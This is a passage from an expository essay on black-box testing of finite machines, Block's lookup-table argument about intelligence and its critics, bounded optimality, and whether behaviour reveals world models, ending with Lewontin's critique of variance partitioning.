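| 1 | dark | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | dark | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | dark | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | lit | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine is dark, which means it is in state 1, 2 or 3. If the experimenter's first input is 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and nothing afterwards can show which of the two the machine was in. If the first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4 and can no longer be told apart. Every experiment has to begin with one of these inputs, so no single experiment can distinguish all three states.

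*Automata* describes Moore's theorem as a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although nothing in this machine is random or indefinite. The first input destroys some of the evidence about which state the machine started in. With two copies in the same unknown state, the experimenter could identify that state by giving 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. The outputs would be lit and dark for state 1, dark and dark for state 2, and lit and lit for state 3.

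An experimenter can also learn a machine's current state without learning its original one. In this machine, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 lead to state 3 from all four states. In a five-state example in the MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, the inputs 1, 1, 0 always lead to the same state. After applying such a sequence, the experimenter can predict the machine's behaviour from then on.

### How much testing is enough

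An experimenter who doesn't have the machine's table has a harder task. Without an upper bound on the number of states, a tester can never be sure of having seen everything a machine can do, as MIT OpenCourseWare notes. Moore proved more generally that for any finite set of experiments on a machine, there are other machines that would give the same results but behave differently in some further experiment. For example, the lamp whose contact jams on its thousandth press behaves just like a sound lamp in tests of fewer than a thousand presses.

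Suppose the experimenter knows that the machine has at most K states and can reset it to its starting state before each test. The MIT notes recommend trying every sequence of K inputs, since the machine can get to any reachable state in fewer than K inputs. These tests visit every reachable state, but they don't always settle what the machine will do later. For example, two lamps might each have two states and ignore their buttons. One alternates between dark and lit, starting dark, while the other is dark for one tick and then stays lit. They agree for two ticks and differ at the third.

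Two candidate machines with up to K states each can be treated as one machine with up to 2K states. By the n − 1 bound, if their starting states ever respond differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2K − 1 inputs. For the two lamps, that limit is three ticks, which is exactly when they differ. For a machine with one button and up to 20 states, the experimenter would have to try all 2³⁹ sequences of 39 ticks, or about 550 billion.

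Testing a machine can take very long even when it has few states. Suppose a combination lock opens as soon as the last six digits entered match its code, and then stays open. It needs only seven states, one for each number of code digits entered correctly so far, from zero to six. There are a million possible codes, and every wrong one has the same result, so a failed attempt rules out only the code tried. Attempts can overlap, because each new digit completes a new run of six. A sequence of N key presses contains N − 5 such runs, so guaranteeing that the lock opens takes at least 1,000,005 presses. Mathematicians know how to arrange the digits so that this number is enough. If the lock had to be reset before each attempt, trying every code would take six million presses.

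The lock is consistent with the n − 1 bound, because the right six presses are enough to distinguish it from a dummy that never opens. The bound guarantees that a short test exists but doesn't show how to find it.

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), by the computer scientist Dana Angluin, presents an algorithm that learns how a machine behaves without trying every input sequence. The machine must answer yes or no to each sequence. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott had earlier adopted this simplified form of automaton and called it a black box, as *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) recounts. The algorithm can test the machine on any input history. It can also propose a complete machine to a teacher, who either accepts it or supplies a counterexample, a history on which the proposal is wrong.

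A version of the algorithm for machines that respond at every tick would learn the three-press lamp as follows. The learner first compares histories by their responses to one further tick. After the empty history, after 0 and after 1, the lamp stays dark whatever the next input is, so one state seems to be enough, and the learner proposes a lamp that never lights. The teacher replies with the counterexample 111. The learner checks the beginnings of this history and finds that one more press lights the lamp after 11 but not after 1. The empty history and 1 had looked the same, but adding a press to each gives 1 and 11, after which the lamp responds differently to the next press. The learner therefore adds the continuation 11 to its tests. With this test it can separate A, B and C, and the teacher accepts the resulting machine.

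Angluin proved that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states in the smallest machine and the length of the longest counterexample. But the learner needs a list of the possible inputs, a way to reset the machine before each question, and the teacher. With the combination lock, unless the learner happens to try the right code, it will first propose a lock that never opens, and any counterexample from the teacher must then contain the code. Angluin also showed that random examples can replace the teacher if the learner will accept a machine that is probably right about most examples. If the examples are random six-digit codes, a lock that never opens is right about 999,999 out of a million.

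### A coin in a box

Someone who watches the owner open the lock learns the code in six key presses. But if the owner never makes a mistake, the observer won't find out whether an alarm sounds after three wrong codes. A record of use contains only supported histories, those that can arise when a particular agent and environment interact.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, work out how this affects causal states. In their example, the agent is a controller and the environment has one hidden bit, like a coin in a closed box. At each tick the controller either resets the coin by tossing it again or holds it as it is. A sensor then reports 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and is wrong with probability η, where 0 < η < ½. The numbers below use η = 0.1.

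The controller has three modes. In the first, it resets the coin. In the second, it holds the coin. If the sensor then reads 0, the controller returns to the first mode, and if the sensor reads 1, the controller goes to the third. There it holds the coin once more before returning to the first.

Start with the environment alone, and suppose an experimenter may choose any sequence of resets and holds. After a reset, the odds that the coin shows heads are even. By Bayes' rule, each report of 1 multiplies the odds by (1 − η)/η, which is 9, and each report of 0 divides them by 9. If the sensor reports 1 after the reset and after each of the next two holds, the odds go from 9 to 81 to 729. If p is the probability of heads, the probability that the sensor will report 1 after another hold is

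η + (1 − 2η)p = 0.1 + 0.8p

For the three histories this is 0.820, 0.890 and 0.899. The predictions differ, so the histories belong to different causal states. Every additional report of 1 raises the prediction a little, and the experimenter can hold the coin for as long as he likes, so the environment has infinitely many causal states.

Yet the coin has only two sides. A deterministic machine with a known start can't have more causal states than internal states, because each history leads to one internal state. In a machine with hidden chance events, a history determines only the probabilities of the internal states, and two internal states allow infinitely many different probabilities. The number of causal states then measures how much an outside observer has to track, which can be far more than the machine stores.

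Now connect the controller to the box and let the pair run. The combined process has five causal states:

| Situation | Controller's next action | Probability that the coin now shows heads | Probability that the next report is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to reset | reset | makes no difference | 0.5 |
| Reset, report 1 | hold | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Reset, report 0 | hold | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Reset, report 1; hold, report 1 | hold | 0.988 | 0.890 |
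| Reset, report 0; hold, report 1 | hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first and last situations give the same probability for the next report, but the controller acts differently in them. There are no other causal states because the controller never holds the coin more than twice in a row, and each reset makes the earlier reports irrelevant.

Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to supported actions, meaning those the controller might take. Each of its causal states is a class of histories that give the same predictions for every supported continuation. Given an unsupported action, such as a hold when the controller is about to reset, the model outputs a special symbol and moves to an extra state that it never leaves. In the example, the restricted model has six states, the five in the table and the extra one. The researchers prove that such a model has at most one more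 state than the combined process, because two histories that give the same joint probabilities for all future actions and observations must also agree about which actions are supported and what each supported action leads to.

The six-state model is exact for predicting this controller and this box in operation, but it has no answer to the question of what the sensor would report after ten holds in a row. Baltieri and colleagues apply the point to reinforcement learning, where an agent may learn a compact internal model from the record of its own actions. Such a model may describe the agent's usual dealings with its environment, and not what the environment would do in response to other actions. (Feedback can also bias the probabilities that an observer estimates from a record, which is a separate problem.)

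### Two controllers with the same record

The same construction applies to the controller, with the roles of actions and observations exchanged. The unsupported continuations are then sequences of sensor reports that the box could never produce. The example has none, because the sensor is sometimes wrong and so every sequence of reports has a nonzero probability. The restricted model of the controller therefore has the same three causal states as the unrestricted one, plus the extra state for unsupported reports. Someone who watched the pair for long enough could work out the controller's entire agent function without choosing any inputs.

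But Baltieri and colleagues note that this is special to their example, and it depends on the sensor's errors. Suppose instead that the sensor is always right. The coin doesn't move during a hold, so the first report after a hold always matches the report after the reset. Compare the original controller with one that uses the report after the reset to decide whether to hold a second time, and ignores the report after the first hold. Both controllers reset once, then hold twice if the coin landed heads and once if it landed tails. Their records have the same probabilities however long they run, although their agent functions are different.

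The functions differ on a history in which the report is 0 after the reset and 1 after the first hold. The original controller would hold again, while the other would reset. With an accurate sensor this history is unsupported, so no record of use can contain it. It is like the blank entry in Ashby's table, except that an experimenter who can disconnect the sensor can fill it in. After a reset and a report of 0, he waits for the first hold, sends the controller a false report of 1, and watches what it does next.

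A supported history can also be too rare to appear in the available records. If the sensor is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently at each tick, its first two reports after a reset disagree about once in 500 cycles. An observer who watches 100 cycles has about an 82% chance of seeing no difference between the two controllers. If the owner then replaces the sensor with a cheaper one that is wrong 10% of the time, those two reports will disagree in 18% of cycles. The two controllers will then often act differently, although nobody has changed either of them.

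## A lookup table that holds a conversation

Two machines can have the same agent function and still work differently inside, as the lamp's three programs do. This difference hardly matters for a lamp, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it can determine whether a talking machine thinks.

Block was arguing against an account of intelligence that grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine might pass one such test by luck, so Block considered a stricter version of the account, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

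Suppose the conversation lasts at most an hour, and the judge and the machine take turns typing one sentence. Only finitely many sentences fit into an hour of typing, so there are finitely many possible conversations. A team of programmers with unlimited time writes a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to every remark the judge could make next, and so on to the end of the hour. They might choose each reply by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the remarks and replies as a tree, follows the branch that matches the judge's latest sentence, and types the reply it finds there.

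This machine's program is its agent function written out as a table, with a sensible reply to anything the judge might say. But the machine only looks up its replies, and Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

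The doctrine doesn't require a thinking machine to work like a human brain. Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do but have different psychological mechanisms, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also accepts that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people designed it. He rules out only processing that applies very simple steps to an enormous memory.

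One objection is that the table runs out after an hour, whereas Aunt Bertha could go on talking, so strictly speaking the two have different agent functions for longer histories. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years, and that a long enough table exists for a test of any given length. A defender of the behavioural account could say that Aunt Bertha would go on indefinitely if she had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. But that is a claim about her memory, motives and language mechanisms, which a purely behavioural account was supposed to leave out.

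### How large the table is

Suppose the judge types 100 words in all, from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible sequences is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The table needs an entry for each of these sequences, because the right reply may depend on every word. (Entries for shorter sequences add only about 0.01% to the total.) The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even at one entry per atom the table would fill 10³²⁰ universes.

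Block considers a larger figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, assuming that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses 100 of them. The tree is smaller than a full list of these conversations because it stores one reply to each remark, so it branches only when the judge types. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has 10⁷⁵⁰ paths. Block suggests saving more space by holding the test in Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words. For the 100-word test, this reduces the number of possibilities from 10⁴⁰⁰ to 850¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹³.

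Most of these sequences are gibberish, and nearly all of them could get the same puzzled reply. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary written English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. On that estimate, 100 words carry 500 bits, which corresponds to 2⁵⁰⁰ or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ sequences, still too many for anyone to build the table.

Block's main reply is that the table only has to be conceivable. The behavioural account claims to describe what intelligence is, so it is false if something could conceivably fit the description and lack intelligence. He also argues, more boldly, that nothing in the physics of the time ruled out infinitely divisible matter. If such matter exists, a store the size of a human head might hold the whole table.

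### What a minute of conversation can rule out

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but argues that Block's table gives us no reason to doubt that a real machine that passes is intelligent. He adds to the behavioural account the condition that the machine must reply sensibly without using storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had anticipated a condition like this, and objected that it concerns the inside of the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. Shieber answers that a conversation can reveal whether the machine meets the condition.

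If the judges' conversations were known in advance, a machine could store replies to those alone. If the judges choose at random, it must be able to handle many more. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations of some length. The probability that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So a machine that passes can almost certainly handle over half of all possible conversations, and if it works by memorising, it must have stored replies for that many.

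Shieber then estimates how much information the universe could store. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, because smaller storage cells have no meaning in current physics. At that density, everything that could have affected a given place since the Big Bang holds fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that covers all sequences of n bits needs at least 2ⁿ entries, so n can be at most log₂ 10²⁰⁰, or about 664. At five bits a word, that is about 130 words. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a memorising machine the size of the universe would fail within a minute. If the estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the machine would last about four minutes.

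Infinitely divisible matter wouldn't make room for the table. According to the holographic principle, a result from research on quantum gravity, the information in a region is limited by its surface area, whatever the matter inside is made of. This reduces the universe's capacity to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

The later paper *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for the time signals take to cross the store. A larger store holds more entries, but the machine has to wait longer for the distant ones. If this delay is ignored, Shieber's revised figure for a store the size of the universe is 36.6 seconds of conversation. If a signal must travel to the edge of the store and back before the conversation ends, the best possible radius is 13.5 light-seconds, and the machine lasts 26.9 seconds. This limit no longer depends on the age of the universe. At a more realistic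 density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius lasts 5.6 seconds.

The same arithmetic applies to existing machines such as Qwen3-235B, the language model that gave 80 answers about Richard Feynman. Its 235 billion weights, at 16 bits each, occupy about 3.8 × 10¹² bits, whose base-2 logarithm is 42. A table in that space could cover about eight words of English, so in a longer conversation the model isn't looking up replies stored for every possible history.

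It could still be unintelligent in some other way. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from memorising machines, and Block has other candidates. One is a hybrid that combines a small tree with a set of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA, which picked out key words in the user's remarks and turned them into questions. Another is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to reproduce whatever that person would type. The storage condition does not rule this computer out, because it can run for a decade on the same equations as for an hour. Block thought it arguably unintelligent, though Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far. The case against the simulation seems much weaker than the case against the table, because something in the simulation corresponds to every step of the person's thinking, whereas the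 table contains only the results.

### Who wrote the table

Another way to resist Block's conclusion is to credit the intelligence to whatever produced the table. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes this kind of argument about consciousness. A GLUT is a giant lookup table, and the GAZP, or Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, opposes the idea of a being that acts just like a conscious person but isn't conscious. A table that outputs good philosophy papers about consciousness is very improbable, so Yudkowsky asks how it came to exist. The obvious answer is that someone computed in detail what a human brain would do and recorded the results. In that case the papers come from a conscious process, and the table passes them on much as a mobile phone passes on a voice.

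Block agrees that the table passes on someone else's intelligence. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He also compares it to a two-way radio, except that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear each question before answering it. The table's authors never hear the judge, and could have died before the judge was born. So the machine itself has the capacity to answer, although the intelligence in its answers is its authors'.

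Crediting the authors doesn't rescue the behavioural account, because the table might have no authors. In a footnote, Block imagines a cosmic accident producing the same machine, with the same entries and replies, and judges it just as unintelligent. This case lacks the conscious source that the argument in *GAZP vs. GLUT* relies on. If a table's origin matters, the accidental table and the authored one differ in an important respect although they have the same agent function. An observer would have to know how the machine works or where it came from, and the function contains neither.

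### The best program that fits

Physical limits enter as an afterthought in the debate about Block's table. Russell and Subramanian instead make them part of what it means for an agent to be good. In symbols, their ideal of the best program for a given machine is

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that run on M

Here M is the machine, **E** is a set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the program's average score in them. An agent with such a program is bounded-optimal.

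Their example is a chess computer with eight megabytes of program memory. This is 2²⁶ bits, so the machine can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. An agent that only had to answer yes or no to each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words could have any of 2^(10⁴⁰⁰) agent functions. Nearly all of these have no program that fits on the computer. At least one of the programs that do fit will have the best expected results in tournaments, and that program is bounded-optimal by definition.

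Time limits can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that must send each letter to the right bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, with quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the coming ten seconds. The fastest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.8, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The middle one scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the slowest 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle procedure is therefore the best choice, even though the slowest reads addresses better. Running all three in order of speed also scores 0.25, because the slowest would finish at 14 seconds, after the next letter has arrived.

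Block's table is too large to fit on any machine, so it can't be bounded-optimal, but a small table can be. The lamp that lights on the third press in a row, for example, needs only six entries, one for each combination of state and input, and no cleverer program would do better. Bounded optimality therefore identifies the best program without describing what is inside it. Russell and Subramanian expect that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

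### Whether success requires a model and a search

The agent structure problem is whether a machine that reliably achieves its goals must contain a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a search, which uses those predictions to compare actions. With unlimited memory it need not, because a table could store the right action for every history. Many people expect such a machine to have these parts, but it is an open question whether they are needed when memory and time are limited.

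A delivery robot might work in a town with 100 crossings, arranged ten by ten, and 180 streets between neighbouring crossings. If the streets are always open, the robot can navigate without planning by using a table of 10,000 entries that gives the next turn for each position and destination. If any set of streets may close each morning and the robot receives a list of the closures, the table needs 10,000 entries for each of the 2¹⁸⁰ possible lists, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁸ in all. A program that stores the streets as a map and searches for the shortest open route fits in a few kilobytes.

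A robot can cope with closures without having a map. If it turns at random at every crossing, it will eventually reach any destination that the open streets reach. By a standard result in probability, this takes at most 2 × 180 × 99 = 35,640 moves on average. So if a delivery may take all year, the robot needs no model to succeed. If it must always take the shortest route, the familiar compact programs all use a map of some kind, but this doesn't prove that every possible program must.

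Real systems also give reason to be cautious about inferring search from behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) notes that the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without the tree search that normally accompanies it. The network takes in a position and rates the possible moves without explicitly trying out continuations. Its calculations might still amount to a disguised search, and the moves alone don't show whether they do.

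### Agents and devices on a grid

What behaviour can establish is how well a description in terms of goals fits it. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal that it pursues. They then use Bayes' rule to compare the two descriptions. If the prior odds are even, the probability that a system is an agent is

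P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agent descriptions, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under an agent description, the triangle has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it. Under a device description, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and therefore 4²⁴ (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴) deterministic devices.

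When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. One route to the blue balloon took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. After 100 random moves, the probability that the triangle was a device was 92%, although neither kind of description fitted well.

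A lookup table can pass this test. The devices in the experiment are tables with 24 entries, and a larger table that sent the triangle efficiently to a balloon would count as an agent. If the method were extended to conversation, Block's machine would get the same score as Aunt Bertha for the same replies. Orseau and colleagues present the probability as subjective, a measure of how much sense it makes for an observer with certain background knowledge to call the system an agent. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

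The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. One version discussed in the paper includes every computable device and gives a description of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). One of those devices is a program that takes a goal and works out how to achieve it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding that program's fixed length to the description, so long records no longer separate agents sharply from devices. Penalising computing time as well as length weakens this effect.

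### Recovering a world model from choices

A theorem that Jonathan Richens and three co-authors published in 2025 makes more progress on the agent structure problem. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal, which may involve many steps. Suppose that for every goal up to some length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then someone who has only the agent's policy, meaning its agent function with the goal as an extra input, can calculate approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

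The method is to offer the agent choices and see where its decision changes. Suppose a light comes on with probability 0.7 each time someone presses a button. The experimenter doesn't know this number and never touches the button. The agent's goal is either to pull the left lever and then get the light more than k times in ten presses, or to pull the right lever and then get it at most k times. A perfect agent pulls the lever for whichever outcome is likelier. The probability of more than six lights is 0.65, and the probability of more than seven is 0.38, so the agent pulls the left lever when k is 6 or less and the right lever when k is 7 or more. The experimenter sees the switch at seven out of ten and estimates the probability as 0.7.

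With n presses, the switch comes within one press of the true average, so the error is at most 1/n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If δ is 0.1, a deterministic agent can pick the worse lever only when that lever's chance of success is at least 0.9 times the other's, or at least 0.474. None of the choices in this example is that close, so the estimate stays at 0.7. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results, because such an agent has to know which action is best now, and many different sets of probabilities would make the same action best.

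A lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would fully meet the theorem's conditions, and the experimenter could work out the 0.7 from its entries. Block's own table might not meet them, since replying sensibly to a judge is different from achieving nearly every goal in an environment of this kind. The theorem shows that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent contains information about the world. It doesn't show that the program stores this information in a separate part, consults it when choosing, or searches.

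Someone who opened the machine could find out more. Suppose one program stores the number 0.7 and uses it to calculate each choice. Changing that number to 0.3 would move the switch from k = 7 to k = 3, reversing the choices for k = 3, 4, 5 and 6 at once. The table has no such number, so an engineer would have to rewrite each of those four entries to get the same change in behaviour.

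## Simulated agents that catch falling blocks: dividing an action between environment and structure

An experimenter can infer the 0.7 from a capable agent's choices because those choices suit the agent's environment. The existence of an agent function doesn't justify concluding that the environment determines what the agent does, while its internal structure merely passes the influence along. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon each had a better argument for something like this view.

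### Thirst and a glass of water

Skinner (1953), in *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior*, describes a chain of causes: an experimenter deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If the deprivation determines how thirsty the animal is, and its thirst determines whether it drinks, then the deprivation determines whether it drinks. In symbols, if s = u(h) and a = g(s), then a = g(u(h)), where h is the animal's history, s its inner state and a its action. A scientist can therefore relate drinking directly to deprivation and leave out thirst. Skinner doesn't deny that inner states exist, but he considers them "not relevant in a functional analysis" and calls the external conditions the causes of behaviour.

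He also had practical reasons. Inferring thirst from drinking, and then explaining the drinking by the thirst, explains nothing. In 1953 nobody could make an animal thirsty by changing its nervous system at the right moment, so experimenters had to withhold water or put salt in its food to make it drink. These are good reasons to distrust inner states that nobody has observed, but they apply much less to a lamp or a computer program, whose states an engineer can read and change.

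Skinner grants that if we knew independently how thirsty an animal was, we could predict whether it would drink without knowing its history. As with the spot on Ashby's magnetic tape, an observer can use either the present state or the history. So even if a prediction can leave out thirst, that doesn't show that only the history is a cause.

A more serious problem is that u and g describe the animal. The formula g(u(h)) has no symbol for thirst, but it still depends on how the animal becomes thirsty and what it does when it is. A laboratory rat deprived of water for two days will drink as soon as it can. A kangaroo rat, a desert rodent that can live on dry seeds, may ignore water after the same two days. The deprivation was the same for both animals, so it can't explain why they behave differently.

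### The ant and the beach

Simon begins *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, with an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, and leaves an irregular path that would be hard to describe. Simon attributes the path's complexity to the beach. The ant may follow only a few simple rules for handling slopes and obstacles, and another small creature with the same home might take much the same route. He then extends this hypothesis to human thinking.

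This is an empirical claim, which Simon proposes to test by seeing whether a few simple rules reproduce the ant's behaviour on this beach and similar ones. If they do, a program of a few lines could produce a path with a hundred bends, and nearly all the information in a description of the path would come from the beach. That may well be true of ants, but it doesn't follow that the rules have little influence on the path, because a small difference in structure can turn a winding path into a straight one. Simon notes that the ant makes detours because it can't foresee the obstacles ahead. An ant with a map of the beach would make fewer, and a bee flying to the same spot would make none.

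Simon counts most of what a person remembers as part of the environment to which the person adapts. A chess master's knowledge of openings, for example, is part of the master's environment. Two people who differ only in what they remember then have the same structure in different environments. This makes Simon's hypothesis more plausible, but partly by moving the boundary between person and environment, as with the customer-support agent's note about a refund.

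### Chomsky's reply to Skinner

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) attacks the account of language in Skinner's book, published two years earlier. He doesn't object to describing responses as a function of past inputs. He points out that without independent evidence about the nervous system, anyone who wants to explain behaviour has only a record of inputs and responses, and looks for the function that connects them. For the researcher, this is "nothing more than the definition of his problem". People disagree about how complicated the function is and how much the organism contributes to it. Skinner believed that the speaker contributes very little, and that a few external factors, which he had isolated in experiments on animals, were enough to predict what a person would say.

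Chomsky argues that Skinner's terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. A person looking at a painting might say "Dutch", and Skinner would attribute the remark to subtle properties of the painting. If the person had instead said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, Skinner could attribute that remark to other properties. An observer could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the account can fit any remark but can't predict one. A description of a lamp that counts every influence on it as an input has much the same problem.

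Children learn the language spoken around them, whether Chinese or English. People often take this as evidence that experience matters far more than inborn structure, but Chomsky called the argument superficial, because a brain built to work out grammars from examples would give the same result. Two children have nearly the same structure, so differences in input are bound to explain almost all of the difference in what they learn. A cat in the Chinese-speaking household hears the same sentences as the child but learns no language, so comparing the two would make structure look all-important. Chomsky drew neither conclusion. He thought that nobody in 1959 had evidence for any specific claim about how much the environment and the organism each contribute to learning a language.

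### One table out of 16,384

For a very small machine, we can count exactly how much the inputs leave undetermined. Suppose the machine has one button and one light and runs for three ticks. There are 2 possible input histories of one tick, 4 of two ticks and 8 of three, or 14 in all. An agent function assigns lit or dark to each, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible functions. If the observations are 1, 0, 1, the machine uses only the entries for the histories 1, 10 and 101. The inputs select these three entries, but the machine's structure determines the contents of all 14.

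If one machine of each kind receives the same inputs, all eight sequences of light and dark occur, each in 2,048 machines. So the inputs alone don't rule out any behaviour, and they determine the light only once we specify the machine. In eight of the machines, the light depends only on the number of the tick, so the inputs make no difference.

The inputs take three bits to specify and the function takes 14, but this does not necessarily mean that structure matters more. The comparison gives every possible machine equal weight, and a real factory might make only one of them. In that case all the differences in behaviour would come from the inputs.

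### How shares of variance depend on the population

Geneticists face the same difficulty when they ask how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) argues that the question has no answer for a single individual if the causes interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would not measure their contributions. Lewontin considers it just as absurd to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his surroundings.

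Statisticians replace this question with one about differences within a population. They measure the spread of outcomes by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and divide it into parts. The environment's part is the variance of the average outcome across environments, and the structure's part is the variance of the average outcome across structures. If chance plays no role, the remainder is an interaction effect, which depends on the combination of environment and structure and can't be attributed to either alone.

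Suppose fertiliser always adds two centimetres to a plant's height and belonging to a tall variety always adds one. The environment's share of the variance in height still depends on how many plants get fertiliser and how many are of the tall variety. The extra height is 2e + s, where e (environment) is 1 with fertiliser and 0 without, and s (structure) is 1 for the tall variety and 0 for the ordinary one. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), and doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four. If e and s are each 1 half the time, independently, the environment contributes 4 × ¼ = 1 to the variance and structure contributes ¼, so their shares are 80% and 20%. If only a tenth of the plants get fertiliser, the environment's contribution falls to 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the shares are 59% and 41%. If all the plants belong to the same variety, the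 environment's share is 100%.

Sometimes neither environment nor structure alone accounts for any of the variance in an outcome. A doorbell light comes on when someone presses its button, while a refrigerator light goes off when the door presses its button. Let e be 1 if the button is pressed and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 for a refrigerator light and 0 for a doorbell light. Then the light is on exactly when e differs from s. If all four combinations of e and s are equally likely, half the lights are on whether or not the button is pressed, and half of each kind are on. Neither factor has any effect on average, so all the variance is an interaction effect, even though pressing the button changes every light.

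If only a tenth of the buttons are pressed, 10% of the doorbell lights and 90% of the refrigerator lights are on. The total variance is then 0.25, of which structure accounts for 0.16.

| Outcome | Population | Environment's share | Structure's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e + s | e and s each 1 half the time | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2e + s | e is 1 a tenth of the time | 59% | 41% | 0% |
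| 2e + s | all agents identical | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 if e differs from s | e and s each 1 half the time | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 if e differs from s | e is 1 a tenth of the time | 0% | 64% | 36% |

The 16,384 machines are close to the fourth row. If every machine and every input sequence is equally likely, the inputs alone explain none of the variance in the third light, because after any sequence the light is on in half the machines. The machine alone explains 12.5%, and the interaction between machine and inputs explains the other 87.5%.

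Lewontin calls such an analysis local because its results hold only for the population studied. He recommends studying the norm of reaction instead, a table of outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment. One genotype's row corresponds to an agent function. In his example of fruit-fly larvae raised at three temperatures, the survival curves for different genotypes often cross, so a genotype that survives better than another at one temperature may survive worse at a different one.

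When curves cross or spread apart, removing one source of variation can increase the total variance. Suppose two equally common varieties of wheat both grow to 100 cm in a cool summer, but in a hot summer one grows to 120 cm and the other to 80 cm. If one summer in ten is hot, the variance in height is 0.1 × 20² = 40. Growing the wheat in a greenhouse that is always hot removes the variation in environment but raises the variance in height to 400.

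Lewontin's paper was part of his campaign against biological determinism, which is described in *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022). He was especially concerned about people who concluded from a large genetic share of variation that changing the environment would do little good. Genes may account for all the variation in who has an inherited disorder such as phenylketonuria, but a special diet can still prevent most of the harm.

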